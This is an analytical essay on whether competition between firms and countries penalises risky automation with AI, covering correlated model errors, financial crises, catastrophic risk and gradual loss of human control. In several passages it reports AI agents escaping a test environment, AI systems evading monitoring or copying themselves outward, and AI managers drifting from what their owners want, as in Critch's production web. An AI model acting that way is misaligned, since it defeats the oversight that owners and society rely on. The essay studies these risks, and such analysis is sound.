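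Distrust after the incidents may have contributed to the stall, as may the delays to research, but Gupta reports neither explanation. Anthropic was still growing, although its agents had also entered outside systems. If customers were punishing such incidents, they would probably have punished both companies.

Investors did not shun Anthropic either, although it had warned them in its listing documents that its models could behave in unintended or misaligned ways. It raised $81.3 billion on 19 November, and its shares rose 17% on the first day although the wider market fell more than 2%, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*. Investors may have judged the risk to be small, or large but mostly borne by others, and we can't tell which from the share price.

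### Competition punishes failures, not delegation

As Knight's case suggested, a firm that fears automation failures can buy better safeguards instead of delegating less. Customers and investors usually react to the losses a failure causes them, and most do not care whether a person or a program prevents the next one. If an automated safeguard can prevent it more cheaply, the firm that installs one and employs fewer people has a competitive advantage.

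Adding an automated safeguard instead of restoring human control is a good outcome when three conditions hold. The failures must be common enough, or well enough understood, that someone can write a rule to catch them. The system must be able to stop without causing much harm. And the firm must bear most of the cost of a failure, so it has a reason to buy a good safeguard. Order limits meet these conditions fairly well. A broker loses some business if it stops trading for ten minutes, but it can lose everything if it keeps trading during a malfunction. Keeping people in charge of such a system for its own sake would make it slower and probably more dangerous.

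The outcome is worse when a failure is of a kind that no safeguard was designed to catch. Suppose a firm's everyday automation errors would cost it $20 million a year if nothing caught them. Automated safeguards cost $2 million a year and catch 95% of these errors, leaving $1 million in losses. Human reviewers catch 90% of errors, so adding them would prevent $0.9 million of that, but they cost $8 million a year.

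Suppose there is also a 1% chance each year of a failure that the safeguards miss completely and that costs the firm $400 million. If the reviewers would stop it half the time, they save another $2 million a year on average. Their total benefit to the firm is then $2.9 million, which is still less than they cost, so even a firm that judges every risk correctly dismisses them. If the same failure also does $1.6 billion of damage to outsiders, the reviewers prevent an average of $10.9 million of harm a year. That is more than they cost, so keeping them would be better for society.

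Dismissing reviewers can also remove people needed for repairs. After CrowdStrike's faulty update, Delta had to reset 40,000 servers by hand. If a company had replaced most of its technicians with automated tools, the update might have disabled those tools too. In a hospital or an aircraft, stopping the system may be unsafe, so someone must be able to take over while it is broken.

A firm could retain this ability by keeping only some of its reviewers. In the example, a standby team that cost $1 million a year and stopped a third of the unforeseen failures would prevent about $1.3 million a year in expected losses. The gain of about $0.3 million would disappear if the chance of such a failure were 0.7% instead of 1%. The team would also get little practice, because the safeguards would catch nearly all the ordinary errors its members might have learned from. Regular drills would help, but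 they would add to a cost that rivals without a standby team do not pay.

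## What happens when competing firms fail together?

A firm that pays for a standby team gains most from it when its rivals break down and it doesn't, because customers can then switch to it. In a common-mode failure, where one cause hits many firms at once, there may be no working firm to switch to, and then competition would not reward the more careful ones.

### One shock instead of many separate failures

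In the earlier example of growth and ruin, 100 reckless firms grew 10% a year, 100 cautious ones grew 5%, and each reckless firm ran its own risk of ruin. Suppose instead that the reckless firms all rely on one AI model and never fail separately, but a flaw in the model hits all of them in the same year. The table shows what share of the reckless group's business the flaw must destroy to shrink the group to the size of the cautious one.

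| Year of the shock | Reckless group before it | Cautious group | Loss that makes them equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.6-fold | 1.3-fold | 21% |
| 10 | 2.6-fold | 1.6-fold | 37% |
| 20 | 6.7-fold | 2.7-fold | 61% |
| 30 | 17.4-fold | 4.3-fold | 75% |

If the reckless group lost half its business in year 10, it would fall behind the cautious group, but after the same loss in year 30 it would be twice the cautious group's size.

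If the flaw ruins every reckless firm, the cautious firms can take the whole market. With a 2% chance of such a flaw each year, there is a 45% chance that this happens within 30 years. Otherwise, the reckless group ends up with 80% of the business. The cautious group's average share is then 56%, compared with 31% when reckless firms fail separately. A weakness shared by all the reckless firms can therefore help the cautious ones, provided they don't have it too.

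Cautious firms gain from a shock only if they come through it better than reckless ones, which is hard when both rely on the same services. A firm may check its AI's output by hand and still depend on the same cloud provider as everyone else. If a shock in year 30 halves every firm in both groups, the reckless group still has 80% of the business, so the cautious firms have gained no market share. Cautious firms that last until the shock must also find the staff and money to serve the reckless firms' customers, who by then bring in four times as much business as their own customers do.

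### Shared suppliers

CrowdStrike's faulty update grounded flights at competing airlines on the same morning. In October 2025 an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud computing provider, took down Snapchat, Signal and many other services for hours. The outage began when automated processes that maintained the internet address of an AWS database interfered with each other and left the address blank. A Cloudflare outage the following month interrupted X and ChatGPT.

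AWS's customers, like CrowdStrike's, had less reason to leave because the outage also hit their own competitors. A customer who moved to Microsoft's cloud straight away might have been hit by an outage there nine days later.

### How alike are the mistakes of AI models?

Firms that share a model can also share its mistakes, even when everything appears to work. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) analyses monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, among firms that hire from the same pool of candidates. An algorithm may rank candidates more accurately than either of two firms' own staff, so each firm gains by using it. But if both use it, neither firm independently assesses a good candidate whom the algorithm underrates. The two firms can then hire worse people overall than if each had relied on its own less accurate judgement.

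*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani et al., 2022) tested whether systems with shared components fail the same people. Sharing training data reliably made outcomes more alike. Sharing an underlying model had mixed effects, which depended on how developers adapted it.

Later researchers have compared the errors of language models directly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, so models don't count as similar just because both are usually right. Errors were more alike among more accurate models, and among models with the same developer or base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that similarity rises with capability, after correcting for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. Harder questions explained little of this trend, and the paper's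 tests suggest that using a different architecture may not be enough to make models less alike.

Every model tends to pick certain wrong answers, which makes it harder to measure how closely two models' failures are linked. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore compares each pair's shared errors with how often the other models in the test pick the same wrong answer as one another. This correction is sensible for choosing between two suppliers, but it removes the errors that every model shares, which are the most dangerous ones for a whole industry.

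*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean the errors rose and fell together exactly. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters, but that range comes from separate research, so the comparison is rough.

The difference matters to a firm that consults several forecasters and averages their answers. If each has errors of the same typical size, averaging n of them multiplies that size by

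√((1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n)

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. Three people with a correlation of 0.2 cut the typical error by about 32%. Three models with a correlation of 0.77 cut it by only 8%.

These results don't show that firms using language models will suffer disasters together. One firm may let a model answer customers while another lets it move money, so the same wrong answer can cost them very different amounts. At least one model tested in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* is also now old. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), a mathematical study of hiring, proves a limit on how much total welfare a hiring market can lose when employers follow shared advice or their own interests. It concludes that monoculture "seems to not pose a grave risk to the overall welfare" in markets of that kind. This is reassuring about everyday hiring, but it is weak evidence about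 the effects of a flaw that stops many firms at once.

### The hedge fund losses of August 2007

Competitors can also fail together because they independently adopted the same strategy. In August 2007 some of the most consistently successful quantitative hedge funds, which pick shares by computer model, lost between 5% and 30% in less than two weeks. They bought some shares and bet against others in roughly equal amounts, which should have protected them from market-wide movements. Yet they lost heavily on 7 and 8 August, when the main American share index rose.

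Khandani and Lo (2007) had no access to the funds' records, so in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* they simulated a simple strategy of the same type. Each day it bought the previous day's worst performers and bet against the best. With positions worth eight times its capital, it lost 4.6%, 11.3% and 11.4% on three successive days, then gained 23.7% on the fourth. A fund that kept its positions all week would have lost between 2% and 6%, but many funds had cut theirs during the losses and missed part of the recovery.

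Khandani and Lo suspect that one or more large funds sold quickly, perhaps to cover losses on mortgage investments. This pushed down the prices of shares that similar funds owned and pushed up the prices of shares they had bet against. The funds were similar because they had searched the same historical data for profitable patterns, and many used risk software from the same few vendors. When other funds then reduced their own risk, which was prudent for each of them, they made things worse for the rest.

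Competition had made the funds more fragile. As money poured into such strategies, the simulated strategy's average daily return, before trading costs, fell from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.13% in 2007. A fund with positions worth twice its capital in 1998 needed positions worth almost nine times its capital to earn the same return in 2007. Khandani and Lo describe the pressure to borrow as an "arms race". If all the funds agreed to borrow less, each could gain by breaking the agreement.

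Khandani and Lo call their explanation tentative and their evidence indirect. Their follow-up, *What happened to the quants in August 2007?* (2011), traces the trouble back to July and adds that traders who normally stand ready to buy and sell began withdrawing their money on 8 August. On either account, no program had malfunctioned. A fund with excellent controls could lose as much as a careless one that held the same shares. But funds that had borrowed less, or whose lenders were patient, could wait for the rebound, so caution still helped somewhat.

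Khandani and Lo compare the funds to companies that insure against natural disasters. In that industry, a shared shock can favour careful firms. When too much money enters the business, premiums fall until some insurers can't afford a disaster. When a disaster comes, only the best-funded insurers survive. Premiums then rise, new insurers enter, and the cycle starts again, so the selection for careful firms doesn't last.

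### Similar technology and the rush to release

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models how similarity changes firms' behaviour before any accident. Two firms each have an AI product that may be unsafe, and each can release it now or test it for a period first. Releasing a product shows whether it is safe, and a firm can withdraw an unsafe one. If one firm releases first and its product proves safe, it keeps more than half the market when the other arrives.

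Suppose each product has a 70% chance of being unsafe. A safe product earns a monopolist $100 million per period, and an unsafe one costs the firm $50 million in liability. Testing catches every unsafe product. A firm that enters the market first keeps 70% of it.

Releasing now loses $5 million on average (30% of $100 million minus 70% of $50 million), so the firms would earn more together if both tested first. But when both products turn out safe, having gone first is worth an extra $20 million, because the firm has 70% of the market instead of 50%. The more alike the products are, the more often both are safe:

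| Correlation between the products' safety | Chance that both are safe | Average gain from going first | What the firms do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | $1.8 million | Both test first |
| 0.5 | 19.5% | $3.9 million | Each releases early if it expects the other to |
| 1 | 30% | $6 million | Both release early |

In the middle row, the gain from releasing early alone doesn't cover the $5 million loss. But if the rival also releases early, the two firms split the market and the loss, and the $3.9 million gain from releasing early exceeds each firm's $2.5 million share of the loss. Choi and colleagues attribute this outcome to the fear of missing out. In the bottom row, each firm releases early whatever it expects its rival to do, and both end up worse off.

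Similarity can also have the opposite effect when testing is unreliable, because a firm can learn about its own product by watching its rival's. Suppose the two products are either both safe or both unsafe, with a 60% chance of being unsafe. An unsafe product costs $100 million, tests miss a quarter of the unsafe ones, and the first mover keeps 60% of the market. On average, each firm earns $10 million if both release now and about $7 million if both wait. If only one releases, it earns an average of $4 million, and the other, which enters only if the first product was safe, earns an average of $16 million. Each firm does better by waiting, whatever the other does, so neither releases.

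Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry, because both firms would earn more if both released. But they show that society is better off if both firms test first, when an unsafe product would do enough damage to outsiders and the two periods matter about equally.

In Choi and colleagues' model, firms learn from their rivals' accidents, and this works best when they use similar technology. But the model assumes that an unsafe product always causes an accident in the period it is released, and that everyone sees it. A system that fails once in 50 years would look safe to a rival that watched it for two. Choi and colleagues recommend higher liability where the potential harm is greater, and measures that reduce the first mover's advantage, such as public support for open AI models. However, if many firms built on the same open model, their failures could become more alike.

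### Why it can be safer to fail in company

Managers find a shared failure easier to excuse. The economists David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein argued in 1990 that this is because able managers tend to see the same truth, while poor ones make mistakes of their own. A mistake therefore makes a manager look incompetent unless everybody else made it too, in which case it looks like bad luck. A manager with private doubts about an AI system may adopt it anyway because rivals have.

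Governments can add to this incentive. *Too many to fail* (Acharya and Yorulmazer, 2007) examines how regulators respond to bank failures. If only a few banks fail, the surviving banks can buy them, but if many fail at once, the regulator finds it best to rescue some or all of them. Banks that foresee this have a reason to make the same investments as each other.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, two banks are each worth $100 million to their owners, and each has a 10% chance of failing. If one fails alone, its owners get nothing and the other bank gains $20 million by buying the failed one cheaply. If both fail, a rescue leaves each bank's owners with $40 million.

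- If they invest differently and fail independently, each is worth $92.2 million on average (81% × 100 + 9% × 120 + 1% × 40).
- If they invest alike and always fail together, each is worth $94 million (90% × 100 + 10% × 40).

The banks therefore copy each other, and the chance that both fail rises from 1% to 10%. In this example, copying benefits the owners whenever they would get more from a joint rescue than from buying a failed rival. In an earlier version of *Too Many to Fail*, Acharya and Yorulmazer (2004) suggest letting survivors buy failed banks at a discount, which raises the reward for being different, and partly nationalising rescued banks, which lowers the value of failing together. They also find that small banks have the stronger incentive to copy each other, whereas the better-known expectation that a bank is too big to fail mainly affects large ones.

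Banks are unusual because their collapse threatens depositors and the payment system. A government might rescue hospitals or payment companies that an AI failure had stopped, but it would have less reason to rescue fifty online retailers. It could still be lenient without a rescue. In 1857 American courts held that a bank's refusal to exchange its notes for coin did not by itself prove fraud when such refusals were widespread. A court or regulator might similarly hesitate to call a firm careless for trusting a system that its whole industry trusted.

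### Do buyers pay for independent suppliers?

Buyers who fear a shared failure can pay to avoid one, which would reward firms for being different from their competitors. In the early 1980s IBM insisted on a second manufacturer for the Intel processor in its personal computer, and Intel licensed the design to its competitor AMD. In 2014 NASA hired both Boeing and SpaceX to build spacecraft for its astronauts. When Boeing's capsule developed faults on its first crewed flight in 2024, NASA brought it back empty and returned the two astronauts in a SpaceX capsule the following year.

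IBM and NASA protected themselves from different failures. AMD could have kept IBM supplied if an Intel factory had closed, but its chips would have had the same design flaws as Intel's. NASA paid for two separate designs, which is much more expensive, but it is a public agency and its passengers' lives were at stake. An ordinary company has less reason to pay so much. After CrowdStrike's outage, many customers bought more from CrowdStrike.

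The value of a second supplier depends on how many of its failures have the same cause as the first's. Suppose each supplier fails on 2% of days. If their failures are independent, both fail on 0.04% of days, or about once in seven years. If half of each supplier's failures have a common cause, both fail on about 1% of days, or nearly four times a year, although the buyer pays the same for the second supplier.

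A company that buys from two AI developers may be closer to the second case than it thinks, since the most capable models make the most similar mistakes. The two developers may also rent computers from the same cloud provider. A developer that trained its model differently could charge more only if customers could tell that its errors were different, and customers with no record of past failures would have little to judge by.

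## Can competition between firms prevent an irreversible loss for society?

When a failure hits a whole industry, courts, governments and other industries remain to rebuild it. Writers on AI risk also worry about losses that nobody could repair, such as a disaster that kills almost everyone or a permanent loss of human control over AI systems. Competition weeds out reckless firms, but that process does not work against such losses.

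### Why selection needs survivors

Selection against reckless firms depends on three things:

- Many firms run the risk many times, so the reckless ones visibly fail more often.
- Other firms survive each failure, take over the customers and can learn from it.
- The loss falls mainly on the firm that took the risk.

Knight Capital's accident met these conditions well, but a catastrophe for a whole society meets none of them. There is only one society to take the risk, nobody outside it can help it recover, and careful firms suffer as much as the firm that caused the catastrophe.

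Suppose again that 100 reckless firms grow 10% a year and 100 cautious ones grow 5%. This time, no reckless firm ever ruins itself alone, but together they create a 1% chance each year of a catastrophe that destroys everyone. The chance of getting through 30 years is 74%, and if society does, the reckless firms have 80% of the business. They would have the same share if there were no danger, because the catastrophe would destroy both groups rather than shift business from one to the other. Nobody could therefore detect the danger by watching which firms prosper.

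Executives would suffer in the catastrophe too, so they have a personal reason to be careful, but each firm controls only part of the risk. If ten firms each create a 0.1% annual risk of catastrophe, an executive who makes one of them safe gives up all of that firm's savings from automation and reduces their own risk only from about 1% to 0.9%.

### How far a firm's incentives fall short

Because of limited liability, a firm's owners do not count harm beyond the value of the firm. Suppose a firm worth $1 trillion saves $5 billion a year by removing human oversight. The table shows how much extra yearly risk of disaster the firm and society could each accept before the expected loss exceeded the saving.

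| Harm from one failure | Most the firm would accept | Most society should accept |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 5% | 5% |
| $1 trillion | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| $10 trillion | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| $1,000 trillion | 0.5% | 0.0005% |

The figure in the last row is less than ten years of world economic output, and many people would put a far higher price on human extinction. Even at that figure, the firm accepts a risk 1,000 times too high.

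Scientists faced a similar decision before testing the first atomic bomb, because some of its builders feared the test might ignite the atmosphere. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable probability at three in a million, and the test went ahead because calculations put the risk lower. Society's limit in the last row, five in a million, is close to Compton's.

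This argument holds whether the yearly chance of a catastrophe is one in ten or one in a billion, so it doesn't imply that one is likely. Laws, technical limits or engineers' consciences may keep the chance very small, but the threat of bankruptcy can't. The argument is weaker for less severe disasters. If an accident killed a million people, the survivors could still punish the firm and learn from what happened.

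### A loss of control without any failure

Kulveit and colleagues describe human influence shrinking slowly while the economy appears to thrive, a loss that would be harder to notice than a sudden disaster.

They point out that workers have received about 60% of American national income for more than a century, and that consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy. Firms broadly serve people because they need them as workers and customers. If AI systems did most of the work, a smaller share of income would reach people as wages, and firms would increasingly produce for other automated firms. People might still live well on investments or government payments, but they would have less and less say in what the economy produced.

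Suppose people direct 95% of economic activity, and that part grows 2% a year. AI systems direct the other 5%, which grows 10% a year. After 50 years, the part people direct has grown to 2.7 times its original size, but its share of the economy has fallen to 30%. Every firm could make a profit every year, so competition would not penalize any of them. Each AI system could also do exactly what its owner asked. Kulveit and colleagues stress that a system can drift away from human interests while each of its parts follows its instructions.

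The drift would be hard to reverse. Firms and workers stop investing in skills that they expect AI to replace, so the skills can disappear before the jobs do. Hendrycks and colleagues add that switching the systems off does more harm as more people's livelihoods depend on them. A government could tax AI companies and share out the money, but Kulveit and colleagues think this would make citizens dependent on the state at the same time as the state stopped needing them. They compare this to governments that live on oil revenue and can ignore their taxpayers.

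Societies have had some protection against harmful customs and institutions, because a practice that badly damaged its own community tended to vanish when that community lost out to others. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI weakens this protection, because AI systems can keep a practice going without a healthy human community. If every country also relied on similar systems, few outsiders would be left to take over from those that failed.

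The slow version of this loss is a forecast. Kulveit and colleagues' own figures show that workers' share of income has barely moved in a century, so the process they fear had not yet appeared in that measure. A lasting fall in the share would be one of the first signs that they were right, though it could have other causes.

### Critch's production web and Christiano's objection

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, imagined how such an economy might end. Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, tells a story that runs roughly as follows:

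1. Companies buy software that advises their managers and later replaces them. Companies that automate less fall behind.
2. The most automated companies in mining, construction and manufacturing trade mainly with each other, until this "production web" can run without anyone outside it.
3. Regulators can't follow what the companies are doing. Consumers get cheap goods, so nobody can show a court that they have suffered harm.
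4. The companies' real objectives, which their early training fixed, turn out not to include keeping people alive. They gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

The story ends the same way whether software replaces managers or engineers first. Critch calls the process robust and agent-agnostic, meaning that it continues whoever performs each step and even if a participant drops out. His example is a group walking to a restaurant, which keeps going if one person wanders off. Competitive pressure keeps the process on course. Bankrupting one careless company would achieve little, because another would take its place in the web of companies. Replacing failed firms is supposed to protect people, but here it helps to keep the web running.

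Paul Christiano, who works on making AI systems do what people want, objected that the story leaves out the most important step, in which the AI systems stop following their owners' wishes. If a company's AI managers did what its shareholders wanted, they would not let the shareholders run out of food, however automated the company was. Owners therefore have a strong reason to prevent that step.

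Christiano also doubted that competition would force owners to give up much. He estimated that if everyone else reinvested 99% of their income and one person reinvested 95%, the economy would have to grow 10,000-fold before that person's share fell by about half. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the fraction of income reinvested, the fall would be closer to a third, which strengthens his argument.

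Critch replied with the example of a board that regularly reviews the decisions of an AI chief executive. The reviews slow the company down, so the board holds fewer of them, even though the AI warns that its decisions will drift from what the board wants. Every board wishes the others would stop cutting reviews, but none can stop alone without falling behind. Christiano answered that a system that keeps its owners content while drifting from what they want is badly designed. He would therefore work on the systems, while Critch would work on ways for companies to agree to slow down.

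Christiano's objection is convincing about the end of the story, since loyal systems would have to stand by while their owners suffocated. It is less convincing about the middle, because owners can correct only the faults they notice. A board that is happy with its profits sees no failure, and neither do its competitors or customers. In 2021, Critch gave a personal estimate of at least 10% for the chance that, this century, rival cultures would lose control of AI by competing with each other until humanity died out.

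### What a record without catastrophe can show

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that a long record of surviving dangerous technology is misleading evidence of safety, because nobody would be around to look back on a catastrophe that killed everyone.

In their simplest model, P is the chance that a catastrophe happens in some past period and Q is the chance that humanity survives it. Among the histories that leave someone alive to look back, the share that contain the catastrophe is

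PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

If a catastrophe has a 50% chance of happening and society has a 10% chance of surviving it, about 9% of surviving societies would have the catastrophe in their past. Survivors would usually find no such event in their history, and might think it 5.5 times rarer than it was. As the chance of survival approaches zero, so does the share of survivors with the event in their past, however likely the event was. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that history can't give a reliable probability for an event that would certainly kill everyone.

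The philosopher Teruji Thomas disagrees in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). Thomas imagines a Martian who has watched the Earth for thousands of generations without seeing a fatal volcanic eruption. The Martian was never in danger and would reasonably conclude that such eruptions are rare. People on Earth have the same evidence, so they should reach the same conclusion. The figure of 5.5 comes from assuming that the true chance is 50%. Someone who does not know the chance must also consider that long survival would be very unlikely if it were that high. Thomas shows that these two effects cancel out in a long record.

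Suppose someone thinks a technology is equally likely to have a 20% or a 0.1% yearly chance of killing everyone. On the strictest reading of Ćirković and colleagues, that opinion should not change however many years people survive. On Thomas's view, the probability that the yearly risk is 20% falls from 50% to 29% after four years of survival and to about 0.1% after 30.

Thomas has the better argument, because it is hard to see why the Martian and the Earthling should draw different conclusions from the same facts. He acknowledges that his argument depends on the disputed question of how people should reason from the fact that they exist.

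The dispute makes little practical difference to AI, because the record is so short. In a decade, an industry of 500 firms accumulates 5,000 firm-years of experience, but the world accumulates only ten world-years. Even on Thomas's view, the four years since ChatGPT's release in 2022 can rule out only yearly risks above about 53%, at the 95% confidence level used earlier for firms. The systems have also changed greatly, so the early years are weak evidence about the latest models. Ćirković and colleagues concentrate on natural hazards and note that deep history rarely helps with man-made ones.

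### Can small failures warn of large ones?

Society may be able to learn how to prevent a catastrophe from smaller failures of the same kind, if those come first. For example, OpenAI tightened its controls after incidents in 2026 in which agents broke out of a test environment, a small version of the loss of control that many researchers fear. The incidents did far less harm to society than the warning might prevent.

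Nobody seems to have measured how often a warning from one kind of failure prevents another kind. The known cases are discouraging. Knight, Boeing and OpenAI all had further failures after a warning, and CrowdStrike's outage did not prevent Cloudflare's.

In the oil industry, one disaster at BP did not protect the company from a different one five years later. In 2005 an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people. An independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, found that BP had taken its falling rate of personal injuries as a sign that its refineries were safe. Slips and falls have different causes from explosions, so a drop in injuries was weak evidence that an explosion was unlikely. In 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP, killed 11 people on a day when managers were aboard to celebrate seven years without a serious injury.

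Lessons from failures have spread more widely where someone was responsible for spreading them. For example, the organization that American nuclear operators set up after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident inspects whole plants, not only the parts that failed in that accident.

If a small failure of the right kind came before half of all catastrophes, and people drew the right lesson from a third of those failures, warnings would prevent one catastrophe in six. That would help, but it would cut a 1% yearly risk only to about 0.83%. These proportions are invented, and the real ones could be much higher if governments investigated every serious AI incident. The slow loss of control may come with no warning at all, because on a small scale it is a company that automates its decisions and makes more money.

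### Do ordinary safeguards also limit the worst cases?

Competition can make society safer even if firms do not care about catastrophe, because some measures that protect their customers also protect against catastrophe. For example, restricting what an AI agent can reach prevents it from deleting a customer's database, and would also hinder an agent trying to copy itself to outside computers.

Society gets only as much of this protection as the firm would buy for itself. As with the human reviewers in the earlier example, the firm will drop stronger controls that cost it more than they save, even if they would remove most of the remaining risk of a catastrophe.

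Some controls may also fail in the cases that matter most. A spending limit works whatever the system is trying to do, but monitoring fails if the system evades it, which the flaw in OpenAI's monitoring could have allowed. Firms cannot test their controls against the worst case by trial and error. Hendrycks and colleagues make this point about AI systems that design their own successors, since nobody can safely run the later stages to see what happens.

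This reply is also hard to reconcile with the hope that small failures will give warning. The better a firm's safeguards are at stopping ordinary accidents, the fewer warnings it gets and the more work it is likely to hand over to AI.

### Would competition between countries select for caution?

Countries bear more of the damage from a disaster on their own territory than any firm does, and they can learn from one another. If one government automated its tax system and the system collapsed, others would probably be more careful. Selection between countries could help prevent failures that stay inside borders, although countries rarely disappear and there are fewer than 200 to learn from.

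Rivalry between countries can reward risk-taking even when a failure would cross borders. In another version of Critch's story, some countries relax their rules to attract automated companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries then loosen their own rules or lose influence. Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivalry to lead governments to accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control, because falling behind looks worse. If three governments each accepted an independent 10% risk, the chance that at least one lost control would be about 27%, and all three would suffer the consequences.

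Hendrycks and colleagues think threats could restrain governments where markets cannot. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, any state that raced for dominance through AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, by interfering with training or even attacking data centres. Sabotage would stop a reckless project before it endangered everyone, which ordinary competition can't do. This depends on rivals detecting the project in time and on the sabotage not starting a war.

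One participant in the debate over Critch's story was more hopeful about agreement, because only a few powers lead in AI, they already regulate companies for much smaller dangers, and their leaders would not want to die. The great powers have had several close calls with nuclear weapons and drawn back each time, which offers some support for this view. But the 77 years since the Soviet Union's first nuclear test are also a short record. By the same calculation as before, they are consistent with a yearly risk of nuclear war as high as nearly 4%.

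Sabotage and treaties are also better suited to stopping a rapid, visible bid for dominance than gradual automation. A government can photograph a rival's data centre from space, but it has much less reason to object when the rival's companies and ministries hand over one more decision to AI each year, particularly if its own are doing the same.
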